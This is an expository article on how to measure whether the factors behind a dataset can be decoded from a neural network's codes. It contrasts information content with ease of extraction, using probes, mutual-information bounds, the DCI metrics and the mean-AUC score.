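# Explicitness and informativeness of learned representations: whether the factors behind the data can be decoded from a network's codes

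## Factors, codes and decoders

In machine learning, a representation is the set of numbers that a trained network computes from an input, such as a photograph, and passes on to the next stage of processing. A representation is informative about an object's colour, for instance, to the extent that its numbers carry information about that colour, and explicit about it to the extent that one can compute the colour from those numbers with a simple rule. Representations are informative about something without being explicit about it more often than one might expect, and much of the research on the subject looks for ways to measure the two properties separately.

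Engineers are interested in this question because they want representations that other programs can build on. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a way to score representations, starts from the aim of making useful information easier for classifiers and other predictors to extract. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks want to find out what a network encodes about its input, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts decoding among their most widely used tools. Both groups need test cases in which they already know the right answer.

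### Data with known factors

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes how most of this research assumes data are generated. First, a small set of meaningful variables take their values, such as the content and position of the objects in a scene. Those values then give rise to an image. The image consists of thousands of pixel values, but there may be fewer than ten variables behind it. A disentangled representation recovers these sources of variation and keeps them separate, though researchers disagree on exactly what the term includes.

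Nobody has a list of these variables for an ordinary photograph, or knows their true values. Researchers therefore build datasets in which they set and record the value of each variable. In this research, a *factor* is a property that varies across the data and whose true value the researcher knows for every example.

MPI3D-Real is a dataset of this kind made from real photographs. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes how researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ETH Zurich and Google built a closed, evenly lit box with a robotic arm in the middle to record it. The arm carries a 3D-printed object at its tip. It comes in six shapes (cylinder, hexagonal prism, cube, sphere, pyramid and cone), six colours and two sizes, roughly 65 and 45 millimetres across. Three cameras sit at different heights, a rotating table puts one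 of three background colours in view, and each of the arm's two joints moves through 180 degrees in 40 steps. The team photographed every combination of these seven factors, which gave 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 photographs.

Because MPI3D-Real records every combination of factors exactly once, the factors are independent across the dataset, and the later measurements rely on this. Red objects, for example, are cubes exactly as often as green ones are. Factors outside the dataset can be correlated. Bananas are mostly yellow, so a program that seems to recognise bananas may be recognising yellow. No such shortcut exists in MPI3D-Real, because knowing one factor doesn't help predict another.

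The team also designed the arm so that its movements would be visible in the images. Each of the six objects looks the same under some rotation, so a joint that turned an object about its axis of symmetry would not change its appearance. The arm's geometry keeps those axes from ever lining up with the joints' axes of rotation.

Even so, the factors are not easy to find in the pixels. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) notes that in this dataset, changing the camera height also moves the tip of the arm in the image. A pixel's value therefore depends on several factors, and no single pixel represents camera height or colour.

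Cars3D is smaller and consists of computer renderings. For *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015) rendered 199 digital car models from 24 angles, 15 degrees apart. The version that Eastwood and colleagues use as a benchmark has three factors: camera elevation with 4 values, azimuth (the direction from which the camera looks at the car) with 24, and car type with 183. Their combinations make 17,568 images. Car type is an unusual factor because a single label covers all the differences between one car and another. Random guessing gets car type right once in 183 tries, compared with half the time for object size in MPI3D-Real, so an accuracy of 60 per cent would be impressive for car type but poor for size.

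### Encoders, codes and probes

An *encoder* is a trained function that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called the input's *code*. If a process g makes an image x = g(z) from factors z, the encoder r produces the code c = r(x). Many papers call the code an "embedding" or "latent". Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, treat "code" and "embedding" as synonyms and prefer "code" where the aim is to recover the factors.

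A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, a common size in these experiments, holds 12,288 numbers. Most codes are much shorter. Some of the encoders that Eastwood and colleagues compare produce 10 numbers, and one produces 512. The 10-number encoders belong to variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The 512-number encoder is ResNet18, which was trained beforehand to classify ordinary photographs. None of these encoders learned from the factor labels of MPI3D-Real or Cars3D, so researchers have to test whether the codes contain information about a factor such as camera height.

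The test needs a decoder, a rule that predicts a factor from the code. A *probe* is a decoder that a researcher trains as a separate model while the encoder stays fixed. The researcher runs the encoder over a set of training images, pairs each code with the true value of one factor, and fits the probe to those pairs. The probe then predicts the factor for test images not used in the fitting, and the researcher compares its predictions with the true values. The encoder must stay fixed because, if training could alter it too, a good score would show only that the network can learn the factor, not that the factor could be decoded from the original code.

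The simplest common probe is linear. For each possible value of the factor, it computes a weighted sum of the code's entries, using learned weights, and adds a constant. It then predicts the value with the largest total. Other probes have more *capacity*, meaning they can compute more complex functions. Some put nonlinear layers between the code and the prediction. Decision trees apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the entries, and their capacity grows with the length of the series.

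Separate test images matter because a probe with enough capacity can memorise its training examples and score perfectly on them without finding any rule. For MPI3D-Real, Eastwood and colleagues fitted their probes on 295,000 images, chose the probes' settings on another 16,000 and reported results on the remaining 726,000, about 70 per cent of the dataset. For Cars3D, the numbers were 12,600, 1,400 and 3,400.

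The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on the question. To test whether their network could handle unfamiliar cars, Reed and colleagues held out 50 car models entirely. This split would not work for a probe that predicts car type, because a probe can't learn the label of a car missing from its training set.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, points out that the researcher must decide in advance which property to look for, a limit that better data cannot remove. Probes for seven factors will not show whether a code also carries information about something else, such as the glare of the lamps on a white sphere. The review also concludes that probing experiments can indicate which information a representation encodes, or which information is easy to extract from it. Distinguishing these two findings takes a little information theory.

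### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain one is about a quantity before looking. For a factor z whose values v have probabilities p(v), it is

H(z) = Σ p(v) log₂(1/p(v)),

where the sum runs over all values and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. When n values are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ n. Object colour in MPI3D-Real, with six equally frequent values, therefore has an entropy of about 2.6 bits, and each arm joint, with 40 positions, about 5.3. All seven factors together come to just under 20 bits, more than half of it in the two joints. A code for these photographs needs to carry no more than those 20 bits to settle every factor, although the image it comes from is 12,288 numbers long.

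*Mutual information* measures how much of the uncertainty disappears once one sees the code:

I(z; c) = H(z) − H(z | c).

Here H(z | c) is the average uncertainty about z that remains once c is known. Mutual information is 0 when the code is independent of the factor, and it reaches its maximum, H(z), when the code completely determines the factor. The definition does not involve a probe, so mutual information does not depend on how much computation it takes to extract the factor from the code. For the same reason, any reversible rewriting of a code leaves its mutual information with every factor unchanged.

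### Four codes for two factors

A small example shows how far information and ease of reading can drift apart. Suppose a dataset contains objects with two factors, shape s (0 for a cube, 1 for a sphere) and colour t (0 for red, 1 for blue). Both are fair and independent, so the four kinds of object are equally common and each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. Four encoders produce four different codes:

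- Code A is (s, t), the factors themselves.
- Code B is (s + t, s − t). It is a *linearly mixed code*, since each entry is a weighted sum of both factors.
- Code C is (s, s XOR t). XOR, "exclusive or", equals 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree.
- Code D is (s, t) with noise. Each entry has, independently, a probability of 0.1 of flipping from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

For the codes without noise, the entries are as follows.

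| Object | s | t | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue cube | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Red sphere | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue sphere | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

In A, B and C, each of the four kinds of object has a different code. Anyone who knows the code and how the encoder works can tell which kind of object was encoded. No uncertainty about the factors remains, so the code's mutual information with each factor is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

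In code D, a first entry of 1 means that the object is a sphere with probability 0.9 and a cube with probability 0.1. The second entry does not help, because colour and its noise are independent of shape. The remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(10/9), or about 0.47 bits. That leaves roughly 0.53 bits of information about shape, and the same calculation gives 0.53 bits about colour. MacKay (2003), in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, obtains the same figure for a noisy disk drive that flips one bit in ten. An entry that was right only half the time would carry no information, so the 90 per cent accuracy here should be compared with 50 per cent rather than with zero.

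A linear classifier can decode both factors from codes A and B. Given two entries c₁ and c₂, it computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. Code A is trivial to decode because the classifier only has to test whether the relevant entry exceeds one half. Code B is almost as easy. Its entries add up to 2s, and the first minus the second is 2t, so suitable weights recover each factor without error.

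Shape is just as easy to read from code C, where it is the first entry, but colour is not. The blue objects have the codes (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the red ones have (0, 0) and (1, 1), so each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square. For a classifier to get both blue objects right, w₂ + b and w₁ + b must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive too. To get both red objects right, b and w₁ + w₂ + b must both be zero or less, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be zero or less. Both conditions cannot hold, so the classifier always gets at least one of the four kinds of object wrong, and its accuracy is at most 75 per cent. The rule "answer blue if c₁ + c₂ exceeds one half" reaches 75 per cent, failing only on red spheres.

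In practice, logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, would do worse than 75 per cent. Because the four points balance exactly, its fitted weights would be zero and it would predict colour no better than a coin toss. A decision tree with two tests in a row, however, predicts colour from code C perfectly.

On code D, the linear classifier gets 90 per cent accuracy on each factor by taking each entry as the factor's value. A classifier with more capacity would not do better. As MacKay explains, the decoder with the fewest errors picks the most probable value given what it receives, and for code D that value is the entry itself.

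| Code | Information about shape | Information about colour | Best linear accuracy, shape | Best linear accuracy, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (s, t) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| B: (s + t, s − t) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| C: (s, s XOR t) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 75% |
| D: noisy (s, t) | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 90% | 90% |

Linear accuracy alone would rank the noisy code D above code C on colour, though C carries nearly twice as much information about colour. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the same pattern in *Use and usability*, a review of what several disciplines mean by "representation". The signal that leaves the retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the signal needs a good deal of further processing before a linear decoder can extract that information.

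Eastwood and colleagues make a similar comparison on the benchmarks, using the true factor values with some noise added, the true values linearly mixed, and the raw pixels. Like code C, the pixels hold the information in an awkward form. On MPI3D-Real, low-capacity probes do well on the noisy values. With enough capacity, probes do better on the pixels than on the noisy values, because no amount of capacity can undo the noise.

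One might want four things of a code: information, ease of reading, separation and use. Code D lacks only information, since a linear probe extracts whatever it carries and each entry concerns a single factor. Code C lacks ease of reading, at least for colour and a linear probe. Code B is complete and easy to read but lacks separation, which Ridgeway and Mozer call modularity and define as each entry conveying information about at most one factor. Each entry of B carries half a bit about shape and half a bit about colour; for example, s + t equals 1 half the time, and that value leaves both factors completely open. Use means that the rest of the network acts on what the code carries. None of the four codes can illustrate it, because it depends on what comes after the code. Suppose that code A feeds a network that sorts objects by shape and multiplies the second entry by zero. A probe would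 decode colour perfectly, but colour would have no effect on what the network did. Baker and colleagues allow for such states, which are relevant to a system's goals and easy to decode but unused, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that probing alone cannot show whether a model depends on the information a probe finds.

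## Informativeness: how much a code says about each factor

A classifier that works on codes has no access to the original image, so it cannot recover the camera height if the encoder has discarded it. If a factor survives in an awkward form, further processing can still extract it. This is the main reason to measure the amount of information. A designer who rejected code C because linear classifiers fail on its colours would be rejecting a code that one more processing step could repair, unlike the noisy code D, which no further processing can repair.

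The designer also rarely knows what the code will be used for. For this reason, *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) concludes that it is safest to separate as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as possible. Mutual information suits that aim because its definition doesn't depend on a task or decoder, so two laboratories that use different probes are at least trying to estimate the same quantity.

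### Prediction error as a score

To measure informativeness, Eastwood and Williams train an encoder on a dataset with known factors and compute the code of every image. They then train one probe per factor to predict that factor from the whole code, and average the probes' prediction errors on test images. The same probes also yield separate scores for modularity and compactness, which they call disentanglement and completeness. Together with informativeness, these scores make up the DCI framework.

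Because this score is an error, lower is better. Eastwood and colleagues later reversed the direction and defined the informativeness of a code about factor j as

I_j = 1 − (average loss of the probe for factor j),

so that 1 is the best score. A value of 0.1 is therefore very good in the 2018 paper and very poor in the later one. Subtracting an old score from 1 does not give the new one either, because the 2018 paper reports root-mean-square errors, while the later version uses squared error for continuous factors and cross-entropy, a loss based on predicted probabilities, for discrete ones.

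The 2018 experiment used computer-generated images of a teapot with five factors: azimuth, elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue. Eastwood and Williams scaled each factor to a standard deviation of 1, so a probe that always guesses the average has an error of 1. They compared four encoders, each with a code of 10 numbers. These were principal components analysis (PCA), which is a linear compression; a variational autoencoder (VAE); the β-VAE, which is a VAE with a stronger penalty meant to separate the factors; and InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that its codes can be recovered from its images. Their probes were the lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of several decision trees.

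| Encoder | Average error, lasso | Average error, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN has the lowest error with the lasso, but the VAE and the β-VAE both do better than InfoGAN with the forest. The codes, and so the information in them, are the same in both columns; only the probes differ. For example, the β-VAE's error for azimuth drops from 0.80 with the lasso to 0.18 with the forest. Azimuth is an angle, and a view from 359 degrees looks almost identical to a view from 1 degree, although the two numbers are far apart. Several entries of the codes behave like sines and cosines of the angle, and converting those back into degrees takes a nonlinear function.

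Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that their score depends on the probe's capacity, so they consider the forest's errors the better measure of informativeness. But they offer no rule for how much capacity is enough, and a forest of ten trees might still miss some of the information in a code.

### Informativeness in bits

Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, try to do without probes. They want measures that require no training, and define informativeness directly as mutual information. Their definition differs from the DCI one in an easily missed respect: it concerns the information that a part of the code carries about the *image*, I(c_i; x), and not about any factor. An entry that recorded only the glare of the lamps would count as informative. Information about a factor comes in under a different name, interpretability. An entry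 c_i is fully interpretable with respect to a factor z_k if

I(c_i; z_k) = H(c_i) = H(z_k),

which makes each a reversible function of the other, and partially interpretable if H(z_k | c_i) = 0, which requires only that the entry settle the factor.

Do and Tran take the image itself into account because a code could score perfectly on all three DCI measures and still carry information about unlabelled things in the image. They therefore consider the DCI scores suitable only for toy datasets, where the labelled factors account for everything that varies.

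Code C shows how far the two quantities can differ. Its second entry, s XOR t, carries 1 bit about the image, since it distinguishes two of the four kinds of object from the other two, but alone it carries no information about shape or colour. The first entry carries no information about colour either. Yet the two entries together determine the colour, so anyone who measured one entry at a time would conclude that the code had lost it. Do and Tran's definitions allow for groups of entries, but mutual information is then hard to estimate. For continuous codes, they estimate it by sampling or by sorting values into bins. With 100 bins per entry, a code of 10 entries has 100¹⁰ possible cells, and a million images would leave almost all of them empty.

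### A lower bound from a probe's loss

A probe offers a way round this difficulty, provided that it outputs probabilities and not just a best guess. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out the derivation. The entropy H(z) is usually easy to find. The difficulty lies in H(z | c), the uncertainty that remains once the code is known, because it depends on the true probabilities p(z | c), which nobody has. A probe supplies its own probabilities q(z | c) instead. Its *cross-entropy* is the average of log₂(1/q(z | c)) over examples, where z is each example's true value, and it splits into two parts:

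H_q(z | c) = H(z | c) + average KL(p ‖ q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. A probe's cross-entropy therefore cannot fall below the true remaining uncertainty, and it follows that

I(z; c) ≥ H(z) − H_q(z | c).

In words, the code holds at least as much information about the factor as the factor's entropy minus the probe's loss.

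The noisy code D is a good test because its true information about shape is known to be 0.53 bits. Suppose four probes all guess the shape shown by the first entry, which is right 90 per cent of the time, but assign different probabilities to that guess. A probe that assigns 0.9 matches the true odds, and its bound equals the true 0.53 bits. An underconfident probe that assigns 0.8 gives a bound of 0.48 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 0.99 gives 0.32. A probe that assigns 0.9999 is penalised so heavily for its mistakes that its bound falls to −0.33 bits, which is true but useless, since information is never negative.

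The derivation uses averages over the true distribution, so the loss must be measured on test data. Using the loss on a memorised training set could overstate the information in the code. Even on test data, the result is an estimate, which becomes more reliable with more examples.

### The argument for the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a researcher who wants to know how much information a code carries about a factor should use the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. This went against the common advice of the time, which was to keep probes simple. Their reason is that every probe gives a lower bound on the same quantity, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the highest bound. On colour in code C, for instance, logistic regression assigns a probability of one half to everything and gives a bound of 0 bits, while a two-step decision tree gives the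 correct figure of 1 bit.

Advocates of simple probes worry that a powerful probe learns the task by itself, so that its success is weak evidence about the code. Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in information-theoretic terms, learning the task is no different from extracting information about the factor from the code. The probe's only input is the code, and it cannot predict a factor on new examples better than chance unless the code carries information about that factor. Later papers disagree about how to choose a probe. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) follows Pimentel and colleagues in picking the one with the best cross-entropy on held-out data, whereas *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends comparing probes with randomised controls rather than relying on cross-entropy alone.

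Pimentel and colleagues applied the rule to language. The inputs are sentences, and the factors are two grammatical properties of the words: part of speech, such as noun or verb, and dependency label, which describes a word's role relative to another word. For example, "love" is a subject in "love is blind" and an object in "greed can blind love". They compared three codes. BERT, a pre-trained language model, computes a word's code from the entire sentence. fastText gives each word one fixed code regardless of context, and a one-hot code only identifies the word. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data and reported its loss on test data. The table gives the remaining uncertainty, in bits, for some of the eleven languages they studied.

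| Property and language | Entropy | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Left with one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Part of speech, Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 |

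BERT and fastText each remove most of the uncertainty about parts of speech and dependency labels in every language. On parts of speech, BERT improves on fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and always by less than 9 per cent of the entropy. Dependency labels depend more on context, and BERT improves on fastText in all eleven languages, but the largest gain, in English, is 0.55 bits, or 12 per cent. In five languages the gain is below 5 per cent. Pimentel and colleagues infer that a word's part of speech is seldom ambiguous, which makes it a poor test of what a model learns from context.

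The Turkish and Tamil figures for parts of speech cannot be right as measurements of information. If BERT gives a different code to every word in every sentence, its code identifies the word, and the word determines the fastText code. BERT's code must therefore hold at least as much information as fastText's, yet the Turkish estimate is 0.13 bits lower for BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the probes, which came closer to the true probabilities with fastText than with BERT. Each estimate is a valid lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the true difference and can have the wrong sign. The method is therefore more reliable for showing that one code contains information about a property than for ranking two codes.

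### The raw-pixel objection

The reasoning about BERT and fastText is an instance of a general theorem, the *data processing inequality*. When an encoder computes a code c from an image x, without access to the factor z,

I(z; c) ≤ I(z; x).

The inequality holds because a code computed from an image adds no information about the factor beyond what the image contains. The image and the code together therefore contain exactly I(z; x), and the code alone cannot contain more than the two together. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the inequality to guide training: since an encoder can only lose information, it should be trained to lose as little as possible.

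The data processing inequality is a reason to measure information, because it implies that a classifier cannot recover what an encoder has discarded. But it also implies that no code can be more informative about the factors than the pixels are, so an encoder that returned the pixels unchanged would get the highest possible score.

In benchmarks, learned codes have mostly scored no higher than the raw pixels. When Eastwood and colleagues gave their probes the raw pixels of MPI3D-Real, the informativeness score I was 0.99 with neural networks, 0.97 with random Fourier features (a linear classifier on top of many fixed random nonlinear functions) and 0.96 with random forests. The VAE, the β-VAE and the pre-trained ResNet18 did not beat these scores; the VAE's were 0.99, 0.97 and 0.93. Longer autoencoder codes, of 100 and 500 numbers, scored slightly higher than the pixels with neural networks,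 at 1.0. The gap was larger on Cars3D with random Fourier features, where the VAE's code scored 0.91 and the pixels scored 0.87. By the data processing inequality, none of these encoders can have added information about the factors, so where the pixels scored lower, the probes must have failed to extract some of the information in them.

Pimentel and colleagues take this argument further for language. If every sentence has its own code, the encoding is reversible, so we know without running any experiment that BERT's codes contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. With perfect probes, the gap between BERT and fastText would equal the information that the rest of a sentence adds about a word whose identity is already known. The gap would therefore measure a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, rather than of BERT.

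In 2020 it was a plausible assumption that different texts have different codes. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved this for decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2, though not for BERT, which is built differently, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Under mild conditions, different prompts give different codes at the last position with probability 1. The proof relies on how smoothly a transformer's output depends on its parameters. Because of this smoothness, the parameter settings that give two particular prompts the same code form a set of zero volume, and neither random initialisation nor training by gradient descent ends up in it. Rounding the numbers or giving two words identical input vectors can break the guarantee. In billions of comparisons across six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same code. They also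 recovered the exact text from the codes at all positions by trying candidate words at each position until the code matched.

The theorem covers random initialisation, so an untrained transformer's codes contain as much information about the grammar of a prompt as those of the trained model. Similarly, *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a small decoder reconstructs images more faithfully from an untrained vision transformer than from the pre-trained version of the same network. Training helps these encoders in some way other than adding information, so a measure of information alone will not detect the benefit.

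### Replies that limit the observer

The objection assumes an observer who knows the true probabilities, and several replies drop that assumption. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, first prove a version of the inequality for accuracy, showing that no processing of the input can help the best possible classifier. They then study a classifier that learns from N labelled examples of two classes, which form round clouds of points in d dimensions. It estimates the centre of each cloud and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. With unlimited data it becomes the best possible classifier. For every finite N, however, first projecting the data onto fewer dimensions lowers its error (by a close approximation), provided the projection keeps the direction that separates the classes.

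The effect can be large. With 10,000 dimensions, 100 examples per class, and class centres four standard deviations apart, Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives an error of about 29 per cent on the raw data and about 3 per cent after projection to 100 dimensions. The best possible classifier would err 2.3 per cent of the time in both cases. The projection adds no information about the class, but it removes 9,900 dimensions of noise that would make the estimates of the centres less accurate. The projection can also be learned from unlabelled data, which makes it similar to what an encoder does.

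Pimentel's own later work generalises the point. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, replace the all-knowing observer with an agent that starts from prior beliefs and learns from a dataset d_N of N labelled examples. Their *Bayesian mutual information* is

I_θ(c → z | d_N) = H_θ(z | d_N) − H_θ(z | c, d_N).

Both terms are cross-entropies that use the agent's probabilities but average over the true distribution. The quantity measures how much better the agent predicts the factor when it has the code. Pimentel and Cotterell choose the priors so that the quantity is zero before the agent has seen any examples. As the data grow, it approaches the ordinary mutual information if the agent can represent the true distribution. Otherwise, it approaches V-information, the most information that a restricted family of probes can extract.

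This quantity can be negative, and an encoder can increase it because the data processing inequality does not hold for it. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to predict grammatical labels, using from one example to all of a language's annotated data. With little data on English dependency labels, codes from BERT and its relatives made predictions worse than using no code, because the probes overfitted these high-dimensional codes. fastText codes already improved predictions with that little data. In the part-of-speech experiments, codes that assigned each word a fixed set of random numbers started far behind fastText and slowly approached it as the training data grew, most visibly in English. This matches the theory, because both kinds of code identify the word and so carry the same information.

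In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) limit the observer's computing time instead of its data. They point to pseudorandom number generators, which use a fixed rule to expand a short seed into a long sequence. The sequence contains no more information than the seed, but an observer with realistic computing power and no access to the seed can't distinguish it from coin tosses. They argue that deterministic processing can create information for such an observer, and that the amount of information in an object depends on the observer.

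These replies explain why encoders are useful, but they do little to justify measuring the amount of information, because each replaces mutual information with a quantity that depends on how much data or computation the observer has. Pimentel and Cotterell present theirs as a measure of ease of extraction, and accept that a pre-trained encoder would be pointless with unlimited data and computation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also separates the amount of information from the ease of extracting it, in this case for language models. The codes determine a single correct answer, but it is difficult to compute efficiently.

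### Finding what an encoder has lost

Informativeness is still worth measuring when encoders discard information, as image encoders often do. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) tested how well a linear decoder could rebuild small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in nine networks trained to classify photographs. Excluding layers that process one position at a time, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer. At the last, it recovered between 10 and 40 per cent in seven of the nine networks. Many of these layers have fewer outputs than inputs, and a common operation in them sets all negative numbers to zero, so different inputs can produce the same output. The figures are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more. Neighbouring patches also overlap, so a layer's outputs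 taken together may retain more than the output for one patch.

Scoring each factor separately shows whether a code has lost information about a factor or only pixel noise, which a reconstruction score cannot show. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths on MPI3D-Real, which has seven factors. The informativeness score I was 0.75 with 5 numbers in the code, 0.92 with 7 and 0.99 with 10. The shortest code had apparently lost information that the longer ones kept, and checking the seven probes one by one would show which factors were affected.

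"Apparently" is needed because the probe's score gives only a lower bound on the information in the code. A good score on test data is evidence that the information is present, but a bad score may mean that the encoder lost the factor or that the probe failed to decode it. Five numbers of unlimited precision could in principle hold all seven factors, for instance by packing two of them into the digits of one number, and an ordinary probe would be unlikely to separate them. To make a convincing case that the encoder lost a factor, a researcher has to try stronger probes until the score stops improving and check that these probes can predict the factor from the original images.

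Raw pixels are useful for that check because they set the upper limit on informativeness. On Cars3D, the code of the pre-trained ResNet18 scored below the pixels with all three kinds of probe: 0.88 against 0.95 with neural networks, 0.83 against 0.87 with random Fourier features, and 0.62 against 0.86 with random forests. The agreement between probes suggests that ResNet18 discarded some information about the cars or the camera, but how much is less certain. Under the best-probe rule, we would compare 0.88 with 0.95 and attribute most of the much larger gap with random forests to the forests themselves.

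The same approach can show where a larger system loses information. In a vision-language model, a connector converts image codes into a form the language model accepts. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) trains a model to rebuild the original image codes from the connector's output and maps the error patch by patch. If a patch has a large error, the language model may be missing visual detail there, though here too a stronger decoder might have recovered it.

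## Explicitness as the success of a simple decoder

A measure of informativeness cannot rank a trained encoder above one that returns the pixels unchanged. Many researchers therefore hold that information about a factor counts only if a simple decoder can extract it. On this view, code C does not represent colour, even though it determines the colour of every object.

The idea predates deep learning. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) proposed judging how explicit information is by how much computation a given creature needs to extract it. The phrase "the fifth root of 3125" and the numeral "5" both refer to the number 5, but the phrase requires some arithmetic first. Kirsh counts information as fully explicit if it can be extracted in constant time, meaning that the work does not grow with the size of the problem. Explicitness also depends on the creature. The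 phrase is more explicit for someone who has memorised the powers of 5 than for most people, because that person can recall the root instead of computing it.

### Untangling in the visual system

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, argue that recognising objects is usually difficult because the visual information is badly formatted, rather than missing. Each glimpse reaches the brain as the activity of about a million retinal cells, so one can treat it as a point in a space of a million dimensions. A single face, seen in every pose and position and under every light, traces out a curved surface in that space. A linear classifier can tell Joe's face from Sam's only if a flat boundary fits between their two surfaces. In the retina's code, the surfaces are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They don't cross, so the information about whose face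 it is has survived, but no flat boundary separates them.

Their main evidence comes from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the highest stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Linear classifiers accurately decoded an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons in monkeys, despite changes in the object's position and size. Nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, so the success on IT must be due at least partly to the IT code. The comparison is limited, however, because 200 neurons are a tiny sample of V1 and some of the information may have been missing from the simulated code altogether.

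DiCarlo and Cox chose linear classifiers partly because a single neuron could implement one, by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and firing if the total exceeds a threshold. A much more complex decoder would do some of the visual system's work itself. A complex enough one could recognise faces from the retina's output, since the rest of the brain does that. If every decoder were allowed, the retina would count as representing faces just as well as IT does, and decoding experiments could not reveal what the stages in between accomplish. This is probably the strongest argument for requiring a simple decoder.

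Making one factor explicit does not require discarding the others. DiCarlo and Cox simulated two versions of IT, and in both a flat boundary separates the two faces. In the textbook version, each neuron responds to identity and ignores pose, so the code loses the pose. In the other version, the neurons respond to both, and the two surfaces are flat and aligned, so a linear decoder can extract the pose as well as the identity.

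### Mean AUC

Ridgeway and Mozer turn the idea into a score for codes with known factors. For each value of each factor, they fit a logistic regression that takes the whole code as input and separates the examples with that value from the rest. For the shapes in MPI3D-Real, one classifier would separate cubes from everything else, another would separate spheres, and so on. They then compute each classifier's AUC, the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

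A logistic regression gives each example a score, and a user picks a threshold above which the answer is yes. Lowering the threshold accepts more of the true cases but also more of the false ones. The ROC curve plots the share of true cases accepted against the share of false cases accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. The explicitness of the code is the average,

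mean AUC = (1/K) Σ AUC_jk,

where AUC_jk belongs to value k of factor j, and K is the total number of values of all the factors.

AUC suits these unbalanced comparisons better than accuracy does. In Cars3D, only one image in 183 shows a given car, so a classifier that labels every image "some other car" is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Its AUC is only 0.5, because it gives every image the same score.

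Codes A and B both have a mean AUC of 1, since a linear classifier separates every value of both factors. On code C, the AUC is 1 for both shapes and 0.5 for both colours, so the mean is 0.75. No choice of weights can raise the AUC for colour above 0.5. The four objects lie at the corners of a square, with objects of the same colour at opposite corners. Rotating the square by half a turn swaps the two objects of each colour and reverses the order of any linear scores, so blue objects outscore red ones exactly as often as the reverse. The 75 per cent linear accuracy on colour depended on one well-placed threshold, whereas AUC takes every threshold into account.

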